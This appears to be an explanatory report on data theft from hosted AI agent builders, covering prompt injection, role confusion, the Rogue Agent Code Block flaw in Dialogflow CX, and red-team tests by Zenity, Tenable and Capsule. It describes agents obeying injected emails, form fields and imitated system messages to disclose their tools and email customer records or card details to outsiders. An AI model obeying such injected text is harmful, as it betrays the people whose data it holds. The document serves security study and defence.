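# Data theft from hosted AI agent platforms: injected content, persistent code and agent permissions

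## What is a hosted agent builder, and how can outsiders' text become an agent's action?

An agent builder is a hosted service for assembling an AI agent from instructions, data sources and tools, with little or no code. The person who builds and configures the agent, called the maker, may be a software engineer or someone who works in sales or human resources. The finished agent answers customers on a website, sorts incoming mail or updates records. It relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it.

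Microsoft's builder is Copilot Studio. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now offers Bedrock AgentCore; the older Bedrock Agents is now a "Classic" product closed to new customers, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*. Google's Vertex AI and Agent Builder became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Salesforce and ServiceNow offer agents inside the business software that already holds their customers' records. On all of these platforms, an agent is of little use until somebody connects it to company data, and an attacker wants to use that connection.

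### The parts of an agent

The products use different names for their components, but the same six parts recur.

| Part | What it does | What the provider runs | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the next step or the reply | The model's hosting | Which model the agent uses |
| Instructions | Set out the agent's job in ordinary language | Storage, and insertion into each request | The wording |
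| Data sources | Supply documents, records or web pages | Search and retrieval | Which sources to connect, and who may write to them |
| Tools | Carry out actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email | Ready-made connectors | Which tools to attach, and whose sign-in they use |
| Triggers | Start the agent on a schedule or an event, with no user present | The event machinery | Which events count |
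| Code runtime | Executes code that belongs to the agent or that the agent writes | Isolated machines and system patches | The code, and the permissions it runs with |

In Copilot Studio, a language model drives the component that joins these parts, which Microsoft calls the orchestrator. The orchestrator takes a user's message or an event, works out which tools, data sources and scripted conversations the task needs, and outputs an ordered list of steps, which the runtime executes. The orchestrator picks a tool largely by how well the tool's name and description match the request.

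An agent may use more than one model. The security firm Pluto Security built test agents in its own Copilot Studio environment and found that a single user message could pass through three models: one for planning, one for prompts inside a scripted conversation and one for operating a browser. When the second model refused hostile prompts, the orchestrator kept planning with its other tools and trusted their output instead of treating the refusal as a warning.

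Responsibility for security follows the split in the table. AWS's *Security and access controls* makes Amazon responsible for the infrastructure, the isolation between sessions and the code of the AgentCore harness, the ready-made program that runs an agent's loop around the model. The customer's responsibilities include access rules, the trustworthiness of any instruction files the agent loads, and the prevention of prompt injection. The harness checks that a request has the right structure but does not inspect what the text means. Microsoft divides responsibility by type of service. A company that buys a finished AI product is responsible for less than one that builds its own application on a rented model.

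### Identities and permissions

Cloud platforms attach every action to an identity. AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* separates authentication, which establishes who is signing in, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. Administrators set permissions by writing policies that state which actions an identity may perform, on which resources and under what conditions. A new AWS user or role starts with no permissions, so an agent can reach only what a person, or a set-up tool acting on their behalf, has granted.

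A service account is a non-human identity, with its own permissions, that software uses to run in a cloud. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an application that signs in as a service account can reach everything the account can reach. Google creates and manages some of these accounts, which it calls service agents, so that its services can act on a customer's behalf. Amazon's counterpart to the service account is the role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily by getting short-lived credentials. The role that a running agent or code interpreter takes on is called its execution role.

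An agent can also act with the permissions of the person it is talking to. AgentCore supports this when users sign in through an identity provider and the agent receives a token that proves who they are. If the calling application signs its requests with AWS credentials instead, the harness does not pass the individual user's identity to the tools. This matters for a support chatbot, because one that looks up orders under a single service account can usually open any customer's order, regardless of which customer is using it.

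### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that order 12345 arrived broken and asks for $450 back. The platform combines the maker's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one text and sends it to the model.

Google's guide to function calling, the technique that lets models use tools, explains that the surrounding application runs the function, not the model. The model returns a small structured object containing the function's name and the values to pass to it, here the refund tool, order 12345 and $450. The model chooses the action when it generates this object, through the same token prediction that would otherwise have produced a sentence of reply.

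A permission check can now take place outside the model. On AgentCore, a customer can route tool calls through a gateway that compares each call with written rules before the tool runs, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. The policy engine checks who is calling, which action the call names, which resource it concerns and whether the amount is below a limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule, written in Amazon's Cedar policy language, that lets one named user issue refunds of less than $500. The gateway would allow a $450 refund for that user but block one for $600, whatever justification the model generated. The shop's payment system may then separately check the credentials that the tool presents.

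After the tool runs, its result is added to the text. The model processes the longer text and either calls another tool or writes a reply telling the customer the money is on its way. Amazon's older agent service works the same way, adding each result, which AWS calls an observation, to the prompt for the next round.

Whatever a tool or data source returns becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. In the refund example this is harmless because the result comes from the shop's own system. If the tool had fetched an email or a web page, a stranger would have written some of that text. A rule about identities and amounts does not cover this, because it checks whether this caller may issue this refund and ignores whose words led the model to propose it. Security engineers call an agent misled in this way a confused deputy.

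### Direct and indirect prompt injection

This weakness has been called prompt injection since 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that it arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

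*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker enters malicious instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds them in outside data that the application later retrieves, such as a web page, a document or a tool's response. The user in the indirect case is innocent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source that the agent consults and the attacker has partly written. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey it as though the recruiter had written it.

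Older injection flaws, such as SQL injection, can be prevented. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a search box, and a vulnerable program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from data. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, trusted instructions, emails, documents and tool outputs all become one sequence of tokens, which the same layers of the network process.

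Developers use special markers to label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give each source a different level of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, along with written warnings to the model, as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effect on that activity. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style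 of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 per cent under its correct label, 83 per cent with all labels removed, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The provider controls the labels, but they had very little effect compared with the style, which an attacker can imitate.

The same kind of measurement predicted whether data would leak. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the model was least confused about the source to 70 per cent when it was most confused.

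Models do resist crude attempts. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues hid plain commands in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The commands succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time for every model but one. Text that imitated a more trusted source raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent. The models date from 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about the newest ones, but the team's explanation may still apply. They argue that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but still do not track where text comes from, which would leave them open to unfamiliar ones. David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

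### Two routes to the data

An attacker can try to steal the data an agent can access through the content the agent reads or the code it runs. Most of the known cases of both are researchers' demonstrations, not thefts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies injections found outside the laboratory, but a planted instruction can lead to theft only if it survives the application's processing and reaches the model, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool that can send data out.

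To use the content route, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. Researchers at Microsoft illustrate this with a hypothetical finance agent that automatically processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. The agent can search a store of company documents, update customer records and send email. An outsider sends the mailbox an apparent invoice with hidden instructions telling the agent to look up unrelated sensitive information and email it back. The outsider needs only the mailbox address, not an account with the company or a software flaw. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a shared document they are allowed to edit, and the agent fetches a file the employee could not have opened. A public chatbot is even easier to reach, because anyone can type to it. In all of these cases, the agent uses only tools and data it has permission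 to use, which makes the theft hard to spot with conventional monitoring.

Some sources of an agent's text are easy to overlook. Pluto Security found that the Copilot Studio orchestrator also takes in responses from web addresses that a maker has configured, the instructions of helper agents, and the descriptions that outside tool servers supply for their own tools. When the firm put hostile content in these three channels, overt commands tended to trigger a visible warning, but subtler text got a clickable link of the tester's choosing into the agent's reply. The reply did not indicate which channel the link came from.

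The code route requires more access at the start, because the attacker needs permission to edit an agent or some other way to run code in its runtime. A contractor or someone with an employee's stolen password might have that permission. After that, the attacker doesn't need to persuade a model. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code inside an AgentCore session's virtual machine can obtain the execution role's credentials and then do whatever the role permits. AWS therefore advises customers to grant permission to run commands separately from permission to talk to the agent.

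The two routes can combine. The AgentCore harness has a built-in tool for running system commands. A caller cannot run that tool directly by naming it in a request, because tools run only as a result of the model's reasoning. Injected text can influence that reasoning, so an outsider's text may cause an agent with such a tool to run code.

How long planted code lasts depends on where it is stored. AgentCore destroys a session's virtual machine when the session ends, which deletes any code that exists only there. Code saved in an agent's configuration can run again in every later conversation, as in Rogue Agent, a flaw that let a single code block expose every chatbot in a Google Cloud project.

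## How did one code block expose every chatbot in a Google Cloud project?

Rogue Agent is the security firm Varonis' name for a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform (now also called Conversational Agents) for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. A company may keep several chatbots, built by different people, in one Google Cloud project, which groups a customer's resources and permissions. Varonis' *Rogue Agent*, published on 7 July 2026, describes how someone who could edit one of those chatbots could read the others' conversations and send messages in their name. Google had finished repairing the flaw in June, and neither company knows of a real attack that used it.

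The attack affected only agents that used Code Blocks, an optional feature for adding program code to a chatbot (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker changed the code around the model, so the attack did not involve prompt injection.

Nearly everything public about the mechanism comes from Varonis, which tested it only in its own Google Cloud environment. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google confirmed that it had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue but did not explain how the flaw worked or how far it reached. eWeek looked for a separate Google advisory or a CVE, the catalogue number that identifies a publicly known flaw, and found neither (*Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls*, 2026).

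### Playbooks and Code Blocks

Makers build a Dialogflow CX agent from playbooks, each handling one kind of task, such as taking an order or solving a billing problem. According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, a playbook has a name, a goal, step-by-step instructions, sample conversations and parameters, which store details such as what the user has entered. At every turn of a conversation, Dialogflow copies the playbook's goal and instructions word for word into the model's prompt, after Google's own instructions, which the maker cannot see. It also adds as many sample conversations as will fit. Anyone who edits a playbook therefore changes the text that guides the model.

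A model may not follow written instructions exactly, so Google also lets makers set some of an agent's behaviour in code. Makers write this code in the Python programming language and put it in Code Blocks inside a playbook. Google added Code Blocks on 24 April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*.

Google Cloud's *Code blocks* describes two main forms this code can take. A maker can write a function that the model calls by name, much as it calls a tool. The model receives a description of the function's inputs and output, but not its code. A maker can also write a trigger function, which the model can neither see nor call. It runs automatically at a set point, for example before each of the model's predictions, before each action or when a playbook starts.

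Both forms can override the model. With a few lines of Python, a block can queue actions that run before the model makes its next choice. It can call one of the agent's tools and hide the result from the model, or make the chatbot send an exact sentence that the model did not write. One of Google's examples sends "One moment please" before the agent runs a search. Dialogflow CX has offered an optional check against prompt injection since September 2024, but such a check would not detect Rogue Agent, because its malicious code ran in the runtime and never passed through the prompt.

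Google's page also lists limits on Code Blocks, which cannot make remote calls directly or contain objects that persist data. Google Cloud listed the same limits before the repair, but the runtime did not enforce them then. Varonis found no restrictions on the Python at all. Its test code connected to an outside server, bypassing VPC Service Controls, Google's network perimeter, and made a change that remained after the block had finished. A maker who read the limits could reasonably have assumed that the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do.

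### One shared runtime and one writable file

Google runs Code Blocks on Cloud Run, its service for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Google manages the Cloud Run service that handles Code Blocks, and customers cannot see inside it or change its settings. Within a project, all agents that used Code Blocks shared the same service.

The container held a Google Python file, called the runner here, that ran everybody's Code Blocks. Whenever an agent reached a Code Block, the runner added the maker's code to the end of Google's set-up code, which defined the variables and functions a block may use, and ran the two as a single program. The maker's code therefore had direct access to everything the set-up code defined.

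The runner was an ordinary file on the container's writable file system, and blocks ran under a user account with enough rights to change system files. A block could therefore replace the program that was running it.

Suppose an insurer keeps two chatbots in one project. One gives out branch opening hours, and an outside contractor maintains it. The other handles claims, and the contractor has no access to it. Both use Code Blocks. An attacker who has stolen the contractor's password could have proceeded as follows:

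1. The attacker edits a playbook in the opening-hours bot and puts in a Code Block of their own.
2. The block runs and replaces Google's runner with an altered copy.
3. The attacker restores the original Code Block.
4. A customer writes to the claims bot. That bot's own Code Block, which nobody has touched, goes to the shared container, where the altered runner handles it.
5. The altered runner sends a copy of the conversation to the attacker's server before it runs the legitimate block. It can also make the claims bot send a message that the attacker has written.

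Because the legitimate block still runs, the claims bot can go on working normally.

The third step hid the attack because the Dialogflow console displays each agent's saved configuration, while the altered runner was a file in a running container that only Google could inspect. The attacker needed the hostile Code Block just once, to deliver the altered file, and could then remove the block without undoing the change. An administrator who opened the opening-hours bot after that would have found the approved code. The claims bot would have shown no sign of the attack, since its configuration had never changed. Google's logs also did not record that the file had been overwritten.

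Most of the conditions that made this possible are normal on Cloud Run. Google Cloud says that every container has a writable file system and that Cloud Run isolates containers from one another. This is sensible when a customer runs its own program in its own container, because a program that overwrites its own files harms only itself. For Code Blocks, however, Google put code from several agents into the same container, even though different people might be allowed to edit each agent. Cloud Run still isolated that container from others, but Varonis found nothing inside it that separated one agent's code from another's.

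Changing any one of these conditions would have reduced the damage. If each agent had run in its own container, the contractor's block could have replaced only the opening-hours bot's runner. If code blocks had been unable to overwrite the runner, hostile code would have had to stay in the playbook, where a reviewer could find it.

Varonis calls the planted code persistent but does not say how long it lasted. On ordinary Cloud Run, files that a program writes exist only in the memory of one running copy of the container, called an instance, and are lost when the instance stops. Cloud Run normally stops an idle instance within 15 minutes and starts more instances when traffic rises. Google's internal service may have had different settings, but if it followed these rules, steady traffic could have kept the altered runner in place for a long time, while a night without traffic would probably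 have erased it. Any additional instance would have started with a clean copy of the runner. An attacker who still had access to the opening-hours bot could have planted the file again, but this would have required another visible edit.

Amazon's AgentCore is less exposed to this kind of attack because a file overwritten during one user's session disappears with that session's virtual machine.

### What the altered runner could read and send

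The conversation history was probably the most valuable data an attacker could reach. Google Cloud's *Code block system library* reference says the history contains the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, and a record of the tools the agent used, including the data it sent to and received from each one. An attacker may therefore have been able to see more than the user did. If the claims bot retrieved a full customer record to answer a question about one date, the customer would see only the date, but the full record would be in the history.

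Varonis writes that the history contained the full conversation, but according to Google's reference it covers only the current playbook. When a conversation moves to another playbook, the new one receives a summary of the earlier part. This limit would have given little protection, because the altered runner could copy each part of a conversation as it happened. However, the runner acted only when an agent had a block to run, so how much the attacker could see of a particular chatbot's conversations presumably depended on how often its maker had set blocks to run. A trigger set to run before every prediction would have exposed every turn, while one that ran only at the start of a playbook would have exposed much less.

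The altered runner could also read the session's state, a set of variables that includes the session's identifier and any parameters available at that moment. In the claims bot, these might include a policy number or the customer's name.

According to Google's reference, a block can also call any tool that its agent has. Legitimate blocks made these calls from the same place in the program where the attacker's code ran, so the altered runner might have been able to use the claims bot's tools too. If so, the attacker could have looked up records that no customer had asked about, instead of waiting for customers to bring them into a conversation. This is an inference from Google's documentation. Varonis demonstrated that the attacker could read conversations and session data and send replies, but it does not report testing tool calls across agents.

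The altered runner sent replies using the function that produces messages like "One moment please". Varonis used this function to show how an attacker could collect passwords. The chatbot tells the user they need to sign in again and asks for their details. Whatever the user types becomes part of the conversation history, which the altered runner is already copying. The attacker does not have to build a fake sign-in page or persuade anyone to click a link.

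Users would have had little reason to be suspicious. People are usually told to spot phishing by checking the sender's address and the page's web address, but this request would have come from the company's real chatbot on its real website, possibly halfway through a conversation the customer had started. Matthew Radolec, a field chief technology officer at Varonis, told Axios that users could also have been tricked into sharing insurance or financial information. Varonis did not try the messages on real customers, so nobody knows how many would have complied.

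### The exposed metadata service

Varonis found a less serious flaw in the same runtime. A Code Block could contact the metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on a cloud machine temporary credentials and information about their environment. The researchers used it to obtain an access token for a Google-managed service account.

This account had few permissions, so the token was of little use at the time. Varonis still considers it a serious design fault that the runtime could reach the service at all. If Google had later given the account more permissions, an attacker could have used them in Google's own project, outside the customer's.

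The metadata service and the writable file system are both standard parts of Cloud Run. A program normally uses the metadata service to get credentials for its own identity, which is reasonable when the same customer controls the program and the identity. In Dialogflow's shared runtime, however, code from customers' chatbot makers ran under an identity that belonged to Google.

Google had applied least privilege to this account, which limited what the stolen token could do but did not protect the conversations. Dialogflow delivered those to the runtime for Code Blocks to use, so the altered runner needed no permission to fetch them. Restricting an account's permissions limits what a program can request from other services, but the program can still leak any data it receives during normal operation.

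### What permission to edit one playbook granted

The attacker needed the dialogflow.playbooks.update permission on at least one agent, so someone who could only chat with a bot could not have carried out the attack. The Hacker News concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Google Cloud's *Access control* notes that several team members often work on one agent and that other services may need access to it, so a stolen key for a service account that publishes updates might also have been enough.

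An administrator could grant this permission for a whole project or, by attaching a condition to a person's role, for one agent. The condition compares the name of the resource in each request with the name of the permitted agent. Google's page gives the example of a service account that can use the Dialogflow interface to reach the agent named in its condition, "but not other agents in the project". An insurer that gave its contractor access on these terms would have had good reason to think the contractor could not reach the claims bot.

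If the contractor had asked Dialogflow to open or change the claims bot, the request would have named that bot and Google would have refused it. The altered runner never made such a request, because it was in the shared container and Dialogflow sent it the claims bot's conversations. The permission check worked correctly throughout the attack, but it controlled who could change an agent's settings and didn't restrict what one agent's code could do to another's.

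The permission to update playbooks also let people run Python in Google's runtime, because a playbook could contain Code Blocks and Varonis found that configuring them required no other permission. An administrator might not expect this from the permission's name, since most of a playbook consists of goals, instructions and sample conversations. Playbooks are older than Code Blocks, so people who held the permission before April 2025 appear to have gained the ability to run code when Google launched the feature, without any administrator deciding to give it to them.

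Some of this power was intentional. Makers are supposed to be able to write code that reads their own agent's conversations and sends replies. Even without code, a dishonest maker could rewrite an agent's instructions so that it asked for passwords. Changes like these affect only one agent and stay visible in the console while they are in effect. With Rogue Agent, a change could affect every agent in the project and keep working without being visible in the console.

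What an attacker gained therefore depended on the access they started with. Someone with editing rights across the whole project could already change every chatbot in it, so the flaw mainly helped them hide. It gave the contractor with one chatbot access to all the others that used Code Blocks. It is hard to estimate how many people were in the contractor's position. Google's ready-made roles for a single agent include separate editor roles for flows (scripted conversations), environments, intents and webhooks, but none for playbooks. People who edited playbooks may often have held a broader role, such as the one that gives full control over an agent.

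Varonis rates the flaw as critical. Its possible reach supports that rating, although an attacker had to be an insider or use a stolen account, which made an attack less likely than one anybody on the internet could attempt. An insurer could have protected the claims bot by keeping it in its own project, because agents shared a runtime only within a project.

### Other flaws in Dialogflow CX

Researchers found several other ways to get past Dialogflow CX's access rules in 2025 and 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps public records of three: *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026), *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2025-13427 Detail* (2025). The security firm Tenable described a fourth in *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025). Google has fixed all of them. Google assigned the severity scores in the table, which use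 a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could gain | Severity | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit playbooks on one agent | Conversations and replies of other agents with Code Blocks in the project | No public score | June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-4764 | An account with certain roles | Possible control of the whole project | 9.4, critical | March 2026 |
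| CVE-2025-12952 | Permission to edit webhooks | Project-level privileges | 8.7, high | February 2025 |
| Tenable's finding | Permission to edit tools | Use of other cloud services without permission for them | No public score | October 2025 |
| CVE-2025-13427 | No account | Conversations with restricted agents | 6.9, medium | August 2025 |

The public records list CVE-2026-4764 as a separate flaw from Rogue Agent, although both involve playbooks and Google fixed both in the first half of 2026. GCVE's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, credits it to a different researcher, Sreeram KL. The flaw concerned the feature that lets a maker export a playbook from one agent and import it into another. Google classifies it as missing authorisation, which means that the software carried out an action without checking whether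 the user was allowed to request it. A user with certain roles could import a specially prepared playbook, gain additional privileges and possibly take over the project.

Google has not published which roles the attacker needed or how the import led to control of the project, so outsiders cannot judge how many people could have used the flaw. Its potential effect was wider than Rogue Agent's, because a project can contain databases, file storage and other applications as well as chatbots, and someone who took it over might have reached all of them. The import flaw also had a simpler cause, a missing check that Google had to add. Rogue Agent took place in a part of the system where the existing checks did not apply, so the fix had to involve the runtime itself.

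Google did announce the import flaw itself, in a short notice in its release notes for 7 May 2026, nearly eight weeks after the repair. It told customers they did not need to do anything. In an assessment included in the GCVE entry, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation.

The two flaws from 2025 that involve webhooks and tools relied on Dialogflow's service agent, which is Google's identity in a customer's project. A webhook is a web address that an agent contacts during a conversation to fetch data or start an action. Makers could set a webhook to sign in with the service agent's access token. According to NIST, this let someone with permission to edit webhooks go from having privileges over one agent to having privileges over the project. Google stopped supporting these tokens for webhooks and tools in June 2025.

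Tenable reported a similar problem with another kind of token in the same month. A user who could edit an agent's tools could make the service agent call programs that the user had no permission to call, on Cloud Run and a related Google service, Cloud Functions. This made the service agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tenable's advisory describes the flaw as critical in its summary but lists its risk factor as low.

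In Rogue Agent and both of these cases, someone allowed to edit one part of one agent gained power over other parts of the project. Google let administrators restrict people to a single agent, but the agents depended on a runtime and a service agent shared across the project. Anyone who could influence those shared parts could get around the restriction.

CVE-2025-13427 is different because the attacker did not need an account. It affected Dialogflow CX Messenger, the chat window that companies embed in their websites. Some companies restrict an agent to signed-in users, such as employees. According to NIST, outsiders could get past the sign-in by tampering with the window's start-up settings or sending specially made requests. They could then talk to the agent, draw on the information it had access to and trigger its intents, the types of request it recognises and acts on. According to Google's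 release notes, the bypass arose when an agent used an authenticated interface with an identity from another provider.

An outsider who used this bypass could not change the agent or plant code in it, and Google scored the effect on confidentiality as low. The harm would have depended on what each company had connected to its agent. A restricted agent that could look up staff records might have given them to anyone who asked, but there was little to reveal if it only answered questions about holiday rules.

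## How can an email or a web form make an agent hand over customer records?

An agent that handles customer enquiries has to read what strangers write, look up records and send messages, and an attacker can use those same abilities to steal data. Earlier prompt injection attacks often had to get the data out through a side effect. In June 2023, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a Bing assistant could leak data by displaying an image, as Zenity recounts. An agent that can send email can email the data directly. In 2025 and 2026, three security firms showed agents fetching records with their ordinary tools and delivering them to the attacker by email or in a chat reply.

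### Zenity's customer-service agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients email their requests to a shared inbox. Without human involvement, the agent reads each request, looks up the client's previous projects, works out which consultant should take the case and emails that consultant the background.

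Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy and attacked it. As Sharbat explains in *A Copilot Studio Story* (2025), the agent started whenever a new email reached its inbox. Its data source was a file listing the employee responsible for each customer account. Its tools included one that sent email and one that retrieved records from Salesforce, the customer relationship management (CRM) system, where a company keeps its contacts, accounts and sales.

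The attacker started with only the inbox's address. In the first email, disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions, the attacker asked for the names of the agent's data sources and gave an outside address for the answer. The agent sent the file's name there. In response to a second email, the agent listed and described its tools. Its answer also revealed a built-in search tool that Copilot Studio agents use internally.

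These details helped the attacker write the next two emails, though they are not very sensitive in themselves. Because the orchestrator chooses tools by name and description, an attacker who knows the exact names can get it to use the right one. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the rest of the attack. The third email named the file and asked for its contents, and seconds later the agent sent all of it. The fourth told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and the agent sent back full customer records. Nobody at the company had to click a link or approve a message.

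The amounts of data were small. The test file had about 10 rows, and Zenity estimates that an agent could leak about 100 rows in one message. The reply to the fourth email contained dozens of records, as many as would fit, although Zenity describes that email as exposing the entire CRM. An attacker could presumably have collected more by sending more emails, because the agent answered each one automatically, but Zenity does not report trying this.

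Both tools worked as the maker had set them up. The agent needed to look up the customer who had written in, but the Salesforce tool could also retrieve other customers' records. The agent only needed to email the company's own employees, but the model filled in the recipient's address and could choose one outside the company. If the email tool had accepted only internal addresses, the injected text could still have misled the model, but the records would have stayed inside the company.

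Zenity advises makers to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This suits an agent that serves a fixed group, such as a company's suppliers, but not an inbox that must accept mail from new customers, whose addresses the company doesn't know yet.

Zenity's experiment showed that Copilot Studio, as it stood in early 2025, let a maker build an agent of this design and did not stop it from leaking. It does not show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked. Zenity worked from Microsoft's public video and did not attack the original, which drew on several databases and may have had filters or limits that the video left out.

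Zenity also had a commercial interest in alarming results. In *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the independent site Office 365 for IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports but still calls Zenity's "sobering reading".

Microsoft's response is better evidence that the problem was real. Zenity reported it on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity tried its emails again the day after the fix, and they no longer worked. It inferred from its tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier to filter hostile text, and warned that an attacker could get past it with other wordings.

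### Tenable's travel-booking agent

An attacker can give a public chatbot instructions directly, as its user, instead of hiding them in an email. Tenable tested this case in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) by building a travel agent in Copilot Studio that could book a trip, send the customer a summary and change a reservation. The researchers stored bookings with invented names and credit card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and lists within a company.

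The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions. When they asked it directly which tools it had, it refused to answer. They then used a variant of a known prompt injection to present the same request as instructions to the agent, and it listed every action it could perform.

The researchers had also tried to limit the damage by choosing the SharePoint action that gets a single item instead of the one that gets several, so that a customer who supplied a reservation number would see only that reservation. But when they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the action once for each number and put all three results in one message, including the customers' card details.

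The single-item action limited how much one call could return, but the model could still make any number of calls. The action also did not check whether a booking belonged to the person asking, and the reservation numbers were easy to guess because they ran in sequence.

This part of the test hardly counts as prompt injection. Tenable describes it as a straightforward request with "no tricks, no hacks", so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not have flagged it. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the result to overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions, and says attackers could get past identity checks this way. An identity check that exists only in the agent's instructions offers little protection, because the tool will fetch the record for any reservation number the model supplies.

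An ordinary booking website avoids this problem by taking the customer's identity from the sign-in and adding it to the database query, so a customer who types in somebody else's reservation number gets an error. A maker could build an agent's tool the same way, with the model supplying the reservation number and the surrounding software adding the customer's identity. If the model then queried reservations 23 to 25, the tool would return only those that belonged to the person in the chat.

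The tool for changing reservations had a similar fault. Customers needed it to change their travel dates or the number of guests, but it could write to every field in the booking, including the price. Tenable used a prompt injection to make the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0. This attack does harm by changing the record, so the attacker does not need to get any data out.

The travel agency could have instructed the agent never to change a price, but a misled model could still have done so because the agent had permission. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to particular fields, even if a company has to split up its data. The agency could move prices and card numbers to a separate list that the agent's tools cannot open or change.

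Tenable built the agent it attacked, and a professional developer would probably not have stored card numbers beside travel dates. No real business was behind the agent, so the test doesn't show whether a payment system or an employee would have caught the free trip. Tenable would reply that Copilot Studio lets any employee, not only developers, build an agent and connect it to company data. The firm reports no fault in Microsoft's code, and its recommendations are for customers. So Microsoft had no single flaw to patch, and anyone who sets up the same tools in the same way can expect the same weakness.

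### ShareLeak

Seven months after Microsoft's fix for Zenity's attack, researchers at the start-up Capsule Security found another way to make a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to a stranger. Capsule published the attack, which it named ShareLeak, on 15 April 2026, together with PipeLeak, a similar attack on Salesforce's agent builder, Agentforce. Capsule sells software that checks agents' tool calls and announced $7 million in funding the same day, so it too stood to gain from the attention.

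A company can have a Copilot Studio agent process whatever people submit through a SharePoint form, and some of these forms are open to the public. In ShareLeak, the attacker wrote instructions in an ordinary form field, such as the one for comments, and made them look like a system message, which carries the platform's or maker's instructions to the model. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio joined this text to the agent's own instructions without sanitizing it.

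The agent then abandoned its task. It collected customer data from the SharePoint lists it could access and sent it through Outlook to the attacker's address. The data could include names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

The disguise probably worked because of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. If so, cleaning the form's input would have only partly fixed the problem, because software can remove a fake system marker more easily than an imitated style.

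Two of Microsoft's safeguards failed to stop the theft in Capsule's test. Copilot Studio's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data, and neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online explains why the flag did not block the email. The data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving a company, did not react. According to VentureBeat, this was because the agent used a legitimate Outlook action that the software treated as authorised.

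Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December 2025 and patched it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers did not have to install anything. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, appeared a week after the patch under the number CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data or disrupt the service. An attacker needed no account and no action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical" and knew of no real attacks.

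Reports conflict on whether the patch worked. VentureBeat's headline suggests that data still leaked afterwards, and the news site Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, says the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration".

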